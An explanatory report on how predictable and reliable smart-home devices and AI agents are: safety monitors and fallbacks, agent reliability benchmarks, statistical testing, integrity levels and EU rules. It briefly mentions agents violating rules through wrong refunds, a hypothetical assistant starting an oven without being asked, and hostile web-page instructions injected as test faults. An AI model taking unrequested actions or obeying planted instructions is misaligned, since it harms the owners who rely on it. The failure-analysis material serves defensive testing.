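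The designers had to decide how late the system should act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds from the results. If the system acts less than 1.5 seconds before a crash becomes unavoidable, the intervention doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

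A person can't take over in 1.5 seconds if they first have to work out what is happening, so the system acts first and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The 1.5-second figure comes from trained pilots who were watching the ground, so it doesn't measure how quickly a distracted person can respond. The owner at work in the earlier oven example needed nine minutes.

Pilots can interrupt the recovery, start it themselves, reduce its safety margins for low flying or turn the system off. The designers gave "do no harm" and "do not interfere" priority over preventing collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues report that these priorities were critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. The off switch also increased their trust. One pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The recovery is always the same manoeuvre, which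 pilots know from training, so they can predict what the aircraft will do even if they didn't expect it to take over.

An off switch makes less sense for a heater's cut-out than for an aircraft's automatic pull-up. A needless pull-up can ruin a mission or endanger the pilot, but if a heater cuts out needlessly, the room is only cold for a while. A false alarm is also only a minor inconvenience in a lift, where passengers can usually take the stairs, so the doors should reopen if there is any chance that someone is in the way.

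### When the safeguard causes trouble

Nesti and colleagues consider a monitor's most dangerous error to be classifying an unsafe state as safe. In another experiment, in which a neural network balanced a pendulum, they looked for such errors by varying the numbers in their model by 5%. They found none, but acknowledge that this kind of sampling can't rule them out. A bedroom heater can have simpler problems, such as a sensor on a cold floor that reads four degrees too low. The maker can program the monitor to check whether readings are plausible. If the heater has run at full power for half an hour and the reading hasn't changed, the sensor is probably faulty and the heater should switch off.

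The monitor or the simple controller may also crash. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so a fault in the operating system that the monitor and both controllers share could defeat it. The paper proposes recovering by restarting. A heater's maker could also put the monitor on a separate chip and add a timer that cuts the power when the chip stops sending a regular signal. If all of this failed, the thermal cut-out would still prevent a fire, but it might not protect a child, as the deaths in overheated bedrooms show.

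Frequent fallbacks can surprise people too. If the bedroom heater switched off at 25.3 °C and on again at 25.2 °C, it would click all evening, and the parents might think it was broken. Designers usually prevent this by setting a stricter condition for handing control back than for taking it away. The heater might stay off until the room had cooled to 23 °C, with fewer but longer interruptions. In the pendulum experiment, the simple controller took over when an index of instability reached 1 and gave up control only when the index fell below 0.1. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum waiting time.

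Designers can also try to make fallbacks less common. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lets the safe and complex parts share information about what they perceive, though sharing more could make them less independent. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that change a command only as much as necessary, for instance by reducing a heater's power instead of switching it off. These filters act more smoothly but need more computing. For a bedroom heater, it is easier to limit the temperature people can select. If the maximum is 24 °C, the monitor will rarely have to intervene unless something has gone wrong, and a message such as "room limit reached" can explain any intervention.

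People may also lose the skill to take over, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. The F-16 system partly avoids this by acting so late that pilots still do the ordinary flying. Household devices can avoid it by making manual control require almost no skill. Someone who hasn't touched a heating controller for two years can still press a clearly marked off button, but probably can't run the boiler by hand through a cold week. If a maker expects owners to do that, it should print the steps on the boiler and let them practise in summer, when a mistake won't leave the house cold.

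## How predictability is measured and how much testing a claim needs

A maker can test how predictable a device is by describing situations to owners, asking what the device will do in each one, and comparing their answers with what it does. This is similar to watching a few owners try printed instructions for running a boiler by hand to find out whether the instructions work.

### Asking people what will happen

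Suppose a maker gives 50 owners of a robot vacuum the same 20 descriptions, such as "there is a shoe in the hall and the battery is at 40%". The owners predict whether the vacuum will finish cleaning the hall, which it does in 16 of the 20 situations. On average they are right 85% of the time. That sounds good, but someone who knew only that the vacuum usually finishes could answer "yes" every time and be right 80% of the time. A *skill score* allows for this:

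skill = (share correct − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

The base rate is the share of predictions that would be right if someone always gave the most common answer. Here the skill is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, so the owners avoided a quarter of the errors they would have made that way. Perfect prediction scores 1, and always giving the most common answer scores 0. The students who watched an AI land a spaceship were right about 58% of the time against a base rate of 60%, so their score was −0.05.

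The skill score also distinguishes between the two door locks that each fail on 5 of 100 commands. An owner who knows exactly when the frost-prone lock will stick scores 1, while the owner of the erratic lock scores 0 because they can do no better than always predicting that it will lock.

The score can mislead when failures are rare but serious. If the owner of the frost-prone lock expects trouble on all 20 frosty nights and the lock sticks on only five of them, the owner is right on 85 nights out of 100. Always expecting the lock to work would be right on 95, so the owner's skill is −2. But this owner never sleeps with the door unlocked, while someone who always trusts the lock does so on five nights. It is better to report how many failures people foresaw (here 5 of 5) separately from how many false alarms they raised (15 of 95).

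The choice of situations matters as much as the scoring. A test of only ordinary evenings will make almost any device look predictable, so tests should include power cuts, flat batteries and visitors. The people tested should include some who didn't set the device up. One person's answers to 20 questions are weak evidence, since someone who is right 80% of the time in the long run will get 17 or more right in about two in five such tests. Testing 50 people helps, but if they all answer the same 20 questions, the result still covers only 20 situations.

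### The same request five times

Testers can also measure the device without asking anyone to predict it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and software tools to carry out tasks. The measures fall under four headings:

| | What it covers | How the researchers measure it |
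|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the same task turns out the same way each time | Repeat each task and compare the results, the steps and the cost |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with small changes | Divide its success rate under rephrased requests, faulty tools or altered data formats by its normal rate |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | Compare its stated confidence with the results |
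| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | Subtract the chance of a violation times its average severity from 1 |

*Outcome consistency* looks only at whether a task succeeds. If a task succeeds a fraction *p* of the time, the variance of its result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.25 = (2*p* − 1)²

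The researchers average this over all tasks. With five runs of each task, the possible scores are:

| Successes in five runs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

A high consistency score means little without the success rate, because a lamp command that fails every time scores 1, while one that works four times out of five scores only 0.36.

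Testing a command only five times also makes an erratic device seem more predictable than it is. A command that works half the time should score 0, but some sets of five runs are lopsided by chance, so its average score is 0.2. With 50 runs, the average falls to 0.02.

The 94% benchmark score on simple smart-home commands could mean that the same 6% of commands always fail or that every command fails 6% of the time. Outcome consistency would distinguish these cases, because it would be 1 in the first and 0.88², or about 0.77, in the second.

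### When an agent rates its own work

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean calibrated confidence. After each agent finished a task, they asked how confident it was that it had succeeded, and compared the answers with the results in three ways.

For *calibration*, they sort the tasks into groups by confidence. In each group *b*, with *n* of the *N* tasks, they take the gap between the average confidence *c* and the share of successes *y*:

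calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |*y*_b − *c*_b|

*Discrimination* is the agent's ability to tell its successes from its failures. The researchers measure it by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence.

The *Brier score* rewards both. For each task, it takes the squared difference between the confidence *c* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

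Brier score = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ (*c* − *y*)²

Many textbooks leave out the subtraction from 1, so that lower is better.

Suppose three voice assistants each carry out ten commands and get eight right:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 90% for the successes, 30% for the failures | 0.86 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 99% every time | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

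(Ties count as half a pair.) The assistant that always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't tell which two commands to check. The one that states 90% or 30% is less well calibrated but far more useful, because an owner who checks everything below 50% finds both failures. Good scores don't show that an assistant works well, since one that failed at every command and always stated 0% would have perfect calibration and a perfect Brier score.

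This kind of predictability is narrower than a user's foresight. The rating comes after the agent has acted, so "60% sure the door is locked" is a reason to check the door tonight but doesn't help the owner plan for tomorrow. It also doesn't involve the user, so better calibration doesn't help anyone foresee anything if the app never displays the rating. The frost-prone lock, by contrast, is predictable to its owner even though it has no confidence rating. A maker who advertises "predictability" should therefore explain which kind it tested.

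### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

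Each agent tried each task five times, with the sampling temperature set to zero where the model supported it. The team also rephrased every request five ways, changed the format of the tools and data, and made tools fail with 20% probability.

Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.

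Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Most agents still worked well when tools failed, but rewording a request still made many of them less reliable. This is a problem for voice assistants, because people rarely phrase a request the same way twice. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds.

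The overall reliability score should be read with care because outcome consistency makes up only one ninth of it. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and outcome consistency is a third of the consistency part. Consistency in the steps an agent takes and in the computing it uses together count for twice as much, though an owner who wants a lamp on doesn't care in which order the assistant looked up the lamps. Outcome consistency was also low by itself, so the main finding doesn't depend on the weights. The team deliberately left safety out of the average because 99 harmless results shouldn't cancel one disaster.

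The researchers acknowledge that the two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents do, that they used only one set of supporting software for each, and that another language model judged the safety violations. Running the agents at a temperature of zero may also make them look more repeatable than they are in ordinary use. Neither benchmark involves a home. The τ-bench results are still a useful warning for anyone who builds a household test. Removing the faulty tasks improved calibration, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

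### Whether better models make this unnecessary

One objection is that a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so makers should simply improve accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in the limit but argue that current models are far from it. The formula for outcome consistency shows how close a model has to get. For a given success rate, consistency is lowest when every task is equally likely to fail and highest when the same tasks always fail:

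| Success rate | Lowest possible consistency | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 94% | 0.77 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1 |

Two agents that are both 60% accurate can be very different to live with, but at 99% there is little room for them to differ, so the objection may soon be right about switching lamps on and off. It is less convincing for schedules that involve several devices, where the models described earlier succeeded far less often. An agent that is accurate on a benchmark's commands may also be less accurate when owners use their own wording. Even at 99% accuracy, a household that gives 20 commands a day would have a failure about every five days, and the people living there would want to be able to predict it.

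### Failure rates and operating envelopes

A success rate per task doesn't suit a device that runs all day. Engineers describe such a device by its *failure rate* λ, the average number of failures per hour. If the rate is constant, the chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is

*R*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

A heating controller that fails once in 100,000 hours on average has a 96.5% chance of getting through a five-month winter of 3,600 hours. In 100 homes, three or four controllers will fail that winter on average. The average time to failure of 100,000 hours is 11.4 years, but only 37% of the controllers will last that long.

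Hardware rarely has a constant failure rate for its whole life, because relays and batteries wear out. Software doesn't wear out, but it has faults from the start that cause failures when certain inputs occur, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur in the homes where it runs.

A failure rate therefore needs a stated *operating envelope*, the conditions and limits within which a device is claimed to work. For the controller, this might be indoor temperatures from 0 to 40 °C, a boiler on the maker's list, and any state of the internet connection. The claim also needs a definition of failure, such as a room more than two degrees from its target for over an hour. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a failure definition, an envelope and documented evidence.

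All of this is harder to supply for a language-model assistant. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may meet requests, web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance, and may reach the right result in an unacceptable way. They therefore present their measures as a first step for comparing agents today, not as a replacement for the classical definition of reliability. A maker could get closer to the classical definition by limiting its claim, for instance to a published list of commands in homes with up to 50 devices.

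### The rule of three

Suppose a maker wants to claim that a connected lock fails on fewer than 1 command in 1,000, and tests it *n* times without a failure. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The maker wants this chance to be at most 5% when *p* is 1 in 1,000. Taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. The lock needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It is the formula for staged releases turned round, since 6,000 homes had a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects 1 in 2,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

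The 95% means that if the lock did fail on 1 command in 1,000 or more, at least 95% of tests this long would include at least one failure. The maker can still support the same claim after a single failure, but the test must then cover about 4,700 commands in all.

The tests also have to resemble real use. A lock that tends to fail in frost would still pass if the same door were locked 3,000 times on a warm bench, so that test supports a claim only about those conditions.

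The rule also works for hours. To support a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, a maker needs about 30 million hours without such a failure. One device would take over 3,400 years, but 100,000 devices would need 300 hours each, or 12.5 days.

This is an advantage of connected products, but it has the same limits as a staged release. Twelve days may be too short to reveal a slow or seasonal fault, and a maker that learns of only one dangerous failure in four needs 120 million hours. If the devices are already in people's homes, customers are also doing the testing, and a maker that needs evidence before the sale has to get it another way.

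Even this demanding target allows many failures in a large fleet. At exactly 1 dangerous failure in 10 million hours, a million heating controllers running all year would have 876.

### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical and electronic systems that protect people, such as railway signals, emergency shutdowns and gas burner controls. It sets four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. A level applies to a safety function, not to a whole product (IEC, 2022). For example, a heater could have a SIL 2 function that cuts the power when it overheats, while its app has no SIL.

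The standard uses different targets for functions that act occasionally and functions that act all the time. A valve that shuts off the water after a leak may have nothing to do for years, so its target is a chance of failure *per demand*. Software that continuously limits a heater's power has a target *per hour*. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate how much failure-free experience each target needs at 95% confidence:

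| Level | Failures per demand, fewer than | Demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The two kinds of target are easy to confuse, and a reader can't tell from "SIL 3" alone which one a maker means. Suppose a leak valve has to act once in 20 years in an average home and fails on 1 demand in 1,000. A million homes will have 50,000 leaks a year, and the valves will fail to stop 50 of them. A maker could test the claimed failure rate in a few weeks with 3,000 leaks in a laboratory.

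Most field records don't meet the formula's conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function because it has run for about 100 million hours without failing. They reject this reasoning because the calculation assumes that each run is independent of earlier ones, that the chance of failure stays constant, that someone detects every failure, and that future inputs follow exactly the same pattern as past ones. An operating system that runs for months receives a long sequence of inputs that will probably never recur.

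They also give an example of a condition nobody had thought to record. Developers assured assessors that their software didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working.

If makers had to meet these conditions exactly, almost no evidence from homes would count. For a modest claim, a close match between past and future use is probably good enough, provided the maker treats the result as approximate. A leak valve comes closest to meeting the conditions, because it can start from the same state each time. A voice assistant that remembers conversations is much further from meeting them. Ladkin and Littlewood criticise part of the standard for giving too little guidance. That part is under revision, and Genorma's catalogue entry for the next edition, *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, lists new explanations and examples.

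### Where testing runs out

Some reliability claims would take too long to test. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so observing one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

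Fixing faults during the test doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had fallen each time its programmers removed a fault. The program would have needed 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find.

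Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple guide to how far a clean record reaches. If someone starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A device that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as the maker's record. But if all nine of the maker's earlier products met their target, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one a 10 in 11 chance of meeting its own, which is too low for a device that could start a fire.

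Another idea is to have several teams write the same program and use the majority result. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can assume this independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Some problems are hard enough that different programmers get them wrong in the same places.

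Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the message of their earlier paper still valid almost 20 years later. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but it was then uncertain whether the simulation and the software that judges the results were correct. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since what a maker can show depends on the system and on how much testing the maker can pay for.

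Household devices rarely need software with a one-in-a-billion failure rate, because a simple safeguard can provide part of the protection. Suppose a heater's software lets it overheat less than once in 100,000 hours, and its thermal cut-out fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the two fail independently, dangerous overheating happens less than once in 100 million hours. The maker can support the two claims with 300,000 hours of software testing and 3,000 trips of the cut-out, whereas testing the heater as a whole would take 300 million hours.

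Independent failure is more plausible between the heater's software and its cut-out than between two programs, because the cut-out is a bending metal strip with no code that could contain the same mistake. But a blanket over the heater may both mislead the temperature sensor and keep air from reaching the cut-out, so the maker should test that case directly.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Waiting for failures is slow, and engineers have several ways to find them sooner. Pan and colleagues adapt these to AI.

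*Failure mode and effects analysis* starts before any test. Engineers list the ways a system can fail, the causes and first signs of each failure, and the controls that could prevent or limit it. Pan and colleagues look for failures at four levels. Applied to an oven with a voice assistant, the list might include:

| Level | Possible failure | First sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The assistant hears "150" as "250" | The reply gives the wrong temperature | Confirm high temperatures |
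| Operating loop | It repeats a slow command and creates two schedules | Duplicate entries in the log | Limit retries |
| Conduct | It starts the oven to check that the connection works | A start that nobody requested | Block starts without a request |
| Several systems | Two apps each leave it to the other to switch the oven off | No "off" command in either log | Put one app in charge |

A list like this takes a few days and can reveal problems that years of normal use would not, but it contains only failures that somebody thought of. IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents with industrial control systems, 44% of which were caused mainly by the specification. Testing a device against its specification won't reveal gaps in the specification itself.

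*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault to see how the rest of the system responds. A tester can disconnect the router halfway through a command, delay a reply by ten minutes or make a sensor report −40 °C. Pan and colleagues add faults that matter for AI agents, such as corrupted memory and hostile instructions in a web page. They also describe a driving simulation in which researchers put errors into the modules that detect objects and locate the car. Errors spread from one module to another, and models that treated the modules as independent fit the results less well. Similarly, one bad temperature reading in a home can affect the heating, a window and the heater under that window.

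*Accelerated tests* pack long use into a short time. Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds, which for a door lock could look like this:

- More use: a motor works the lock every 30 seconds, so three years at eight times a day take 73 hours.
- Harder inputs: testers send muddled, repeated and contradictory commands.
- Harsher conditions: the lock runs in frost, on a weak battery and over a poor connection.

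Accelerated testing works best for functions that rarely act. A heating controller's frost protection might start ten times a year, so 3,000 demands would take one house 300 years. A simulator that runs each demand in a minute needs 50 hours. Butler and Finelli observed the same of systems that receive few inputs, but warned that these systems often take longer to process each one. Faster testing also can't speed up rust, and a test under harsher conditions needs an argument for how those conditions relate to an ordinary winter.

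### Counting failures in the field

After the sale, a maker needs a way to collect failures, find their causes and check that the repairs worked. Engineers call this a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Pan and colleagues stress that the reports have to include *exposure*, meaning how much use produced them. They illustrate this with cars that four companies tested on California's roads from December 2017 to November 2019. A disengagement is an exit from automatic driving, not a crash:

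| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest disengagement rate, because its cars drove much further. The rates at Cruise and Pony AI fell by about 7% and 14% a month. Waymo's fell by about 2% a month, but its monthly figures varied so much that the decline could have been due to chance. Pan and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor Waymo's rate rather than reporting progress.

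A count of failures doesn't give a failure rate without exposure, the total time the devices were in use. The recall of Govee's smart heaters involved 113 reports of overheating among about 512,500 heaters. If each heater had run for 100 hours, that would be about one report per 450,000 hours of use. If each had run for 500 hours, it would be about one per 2.3 million. A connected heater can count its own running hours, so its maker should know which figure is closer.

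### What an update does to the evidence

All these results describe one version of a device. Pan and colleagues argue that a maker that changes the model, its instructions, a tool or a permission must record the change and retest whatever it affects, since the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Without other evidence, only another long run without failures can show that the new version is as good as the old one.

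In the British study of control systems, changes made after the equipment entered service were the main cause of 20% of the incidents.

How much new testing an update needs depends on the claim. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 commands, the maker can rerun 3,000 test commands. At 23 seconds each, roughly the speed of one model in the tests of home assistants, that takes 19 hours on one computer, so the maker has no good reason to skip it. To show a dangerous-failure rate below 1 in 10 million hours, the maker needs 30 million new hours of operation. With monthly updates, it would need about 41,000 devices running each version for the whole month, and the evidence would be complete just as the next version replaced it.

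Makers can keep more of their evidence if the safeguards are separate from the software that changes. If a metal cut-out has tripped successfully 3,000 times, those results still count after an app update, but test results for a temperature limit in the same program as the app may no longer hold. This is also a reason to update safety functions rarely and everything else as often as the maker likes. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the next edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements on *regression testing* (rerunning old tests after a change).

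An update can also make an owner's knowledge out of date, even if the device works better than before. Few makers' tests would detect this, because the new version may pass them all. A maker could give the 50 vacuum owners the same 20 situations again and score their answers against the new software's behaviour. If they now get only 70% right, the release notes should describe the situations they got wrong.

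## What standards and law require, and what they could require

Most rules require much less of makers than release notes that describe the situations in which owners now predict a device's behavior wrongly. The main rules for connected devices are meant to keep intruders out, prevent injuries or compensate people for damage. Some also make devices easier to predict, and several contain clauses that could be reused in a predictability standard.

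### Security rules

EN 303 645, from the European standards organisation ETSI, is a widely used security standard for household devices. The current version, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), covers door locks, fridges, hubs and home assistants, and is meant to stop elementary attacks such as guessing a weak password. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. ETSI counted 33 requirements and 35 recommendations in the 2020 version. A maker that doesn't follow a recommendation has to record why.

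The provisions on outages come closest to addressing predictability. A device should keep working locally when the network fails, recover cleanly after a power cut and reconnect in an orderly way. ETSI (2025), a guide to the standard, gives the example of a fridge that keeps cooling without the internet, although its owner can't browse a supermarket's catalogue until the connection returns.

All the outage provisions are recommendations, and the guide lists cases where a maker can't follow them. An internet radio has nothing to play without a network, and a kitchen appliance may go into a safe state after a power cut instead of resuming what it was doing. Both exceptions are sensible, but the maker of a connected bed could also record why the bed needs its servers and still comply.

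A maker must, however, clearly document everything a device can sense, such as sound through a microphone. The standard doesn't require the same for what a device can do. The owner of a lock can therefore find out that it has a microphone, but may not be able to find out that it locks itself at 11 p.m.

The European Union went further with the Cyber Resilience Act, which is law and applies in full from 11 December 2027. Where a product's risk assessment makes them relevant, the Act's requirements include:

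- The device must protect its "essential and basic functions", even after an incident.
- Security updates install automatically by default, but the owner can postpone them or opt out.
- Security updates come separately from new features where this is technically feasible.
- The device records relevant internal activity unless the owner opts out.
- The instructions state the device's essential functions and the date when security support ends.

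Separating the updates would let owners accept repairs without also accepting changes to how the device works. The other clauses help less than they seem to. The log is for detecting intruders, so a maker could comply by providing one that only an engineer can read. The Act also doesn't list the basic functions of each product, and a maker might decide that a connected bed's basic functions don't include its connected features. But the Act treats the maker's own server software as part of the product if the device needs it for one of its functions, so a maker can't easily deny responsibility for a server failure.

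Under the Act, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. The duty concerns security, so it is debatable whether a maker would have to report its own faulty update, like the one that stopped Samsung's refrigerators. The Act's other requirements won't cover devices that reach the market before December 2027 unless their makers substantially modify them, so they won't apply to most devices that people own today.

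The UK's product security regime has applied since 29 April 2024 and is much narrower. It bans universal or easily guessed default passwords and requires makers to publish a contact for reporting security flaws and the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. Buyers can learn from the update period how long a device will be safe to connect, but not whether it will work afterwards.

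The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label from the Federal Communications Commission, which adopted the label's rules in 2024. A code on the label is meant to link buyers to details such as how long the maker will support the product and whether updates are automatic. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the scheme, withdrew in December 2025. Like the UK regime, the label covers a device's security but not how it behaves in normal use.

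### Safety rules

IEC 60730, an international standard for automatic controls in household equipment, sorts software functions into three classes:

| Class | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing that safety depends on | A room thermostat |
| B | Prevents unsafe operation of an appliance | A lock that keeps a washing machine shut while it spins |
| C | Prevents special hazards such as explosions | A gas burner control |

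Class B software has to check its own memory, clock and processor for faults, for instance with regular tests while it runs. Class C needs stronger protection, such as two processors that compare their results. Owners therefore have good reason to predict that certain dangerous things won't happen. But most of the surprises in earlier sections, including the boiler that starts at five in the morning, come from Class A software, which doesn't need these protections.

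The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The text adopted in 2023 sets rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", including behaviour that comes from machine learning. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must also record data about safety-related decisions, which the maker keeps for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

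The owner of a robot lawnmower that learns its route may not know which strip of grass it will cut next, but should be able to count on it staying out of the neighbour's garden. The EU Machinery Regulation requires predictable limits of this kind, but it excludes most household appliances, so a robot vacuum doesn't have to meet the requirement. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU amended the Regulation in July 2026, together with the AI Act, so makers should check the current wording.

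### Rules for AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected performance, override its output and bring it to a safe stop. They can notice unexpected performance only if they know what to expect, so the article indirectly requires some predictability. It doesn't specify how much, a gap that Kandul and colleagues wanted to fill with their lunar lander experiment.

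Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, perform consistently throughout their lifetimes and withstand faults. Makers must state how accurate a system is in its instructions. If a system keeps learning in use, they must reduce the risk that its own biased outputs affect what it learns next. A learning thermostat has a similar problem when it treats an owner's corrections as new preferences.

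These articles won't help most owners of thermostats, vacuums or voice assistants, because their devices aren't high-risk under the Act. AI in a product is high-risk mainly when it performs a safety function and the product needs an independent safety assessment. A gas boiler with an AI safety control could qualify. The Act also lists high-risk uses that aren't tied to products, such as hiring and credit assessment.

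The requirements will also take effect later than planned. The National Law Review reports that a regulation in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products such as the boiler, Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also shows that the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028.

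Two voluntary documents from 2024 are more technical. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers the controllability of AI systems, including whether an operator can observe a system's state, change it, and take over or hand back control. IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design and includes ways to rate how safely an autonomous system fails. Both could help testers check an override or a fallback, though neither would let an owner predict what a device will do next.

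Schoitsch argues in *Trustworthy Smart Autonomous Systems-of-Systems* that standards and test methods handle safety and security well, but highly automated systems go beyond them because they have to respond to unpredictable situations. This argument applies better to a voice assistant than to a heater. For many household devices, the methods already exist, but the rules don't require them.

### Who pays for a surprise

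The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether a maker sells it inside a device or separately. A maker can be liable for damage caused by a faulty update, or by the maker's failure to supply an update the product needed to stay safe.

When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to learn or gain new features after the sale. Under the Directive's preamble, a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A heater's maker therefore can't defend itself by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the heater learned.

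People who claim compensation don't have to prove that the maker was careless, but they must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link when it is likely. A court can also order a maker to disclose evidence, and a clear record of what the device did would help whichever side is right.

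The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover damage to the device itself or discomfort such as a cold night. Makers therefore have a reason to prevent dangerous surprises, but the Directive gives them little reason to prevent those that are only annoying.

| Rule | Status | Main aim | What it helps users foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 303 645 | Voluntary | Security | What a device can sense |
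| Cyber Resilience Act | Full application from 11 December 2027 | Security | When support ends and which updates are for security |
| UK regime | Since 29 April 2024 | Security | The minimum period of security updates |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Voluntary | Security | How long support lasts |
| IEC 60730 | Technical standard | Safety | That certain hazards won't occur |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Safety | That a learning machine stays within its task and area |
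| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Oversight and accuracy | How accurate a high-risk system is and how to stop it |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200, IEEE 7009 | Voluntary | Control and safe failure | Nothing directly |
| Product Liability Directive | Products from 9 December 2026 | Compensation | Nothing directly |

### What a predictability standard could contain

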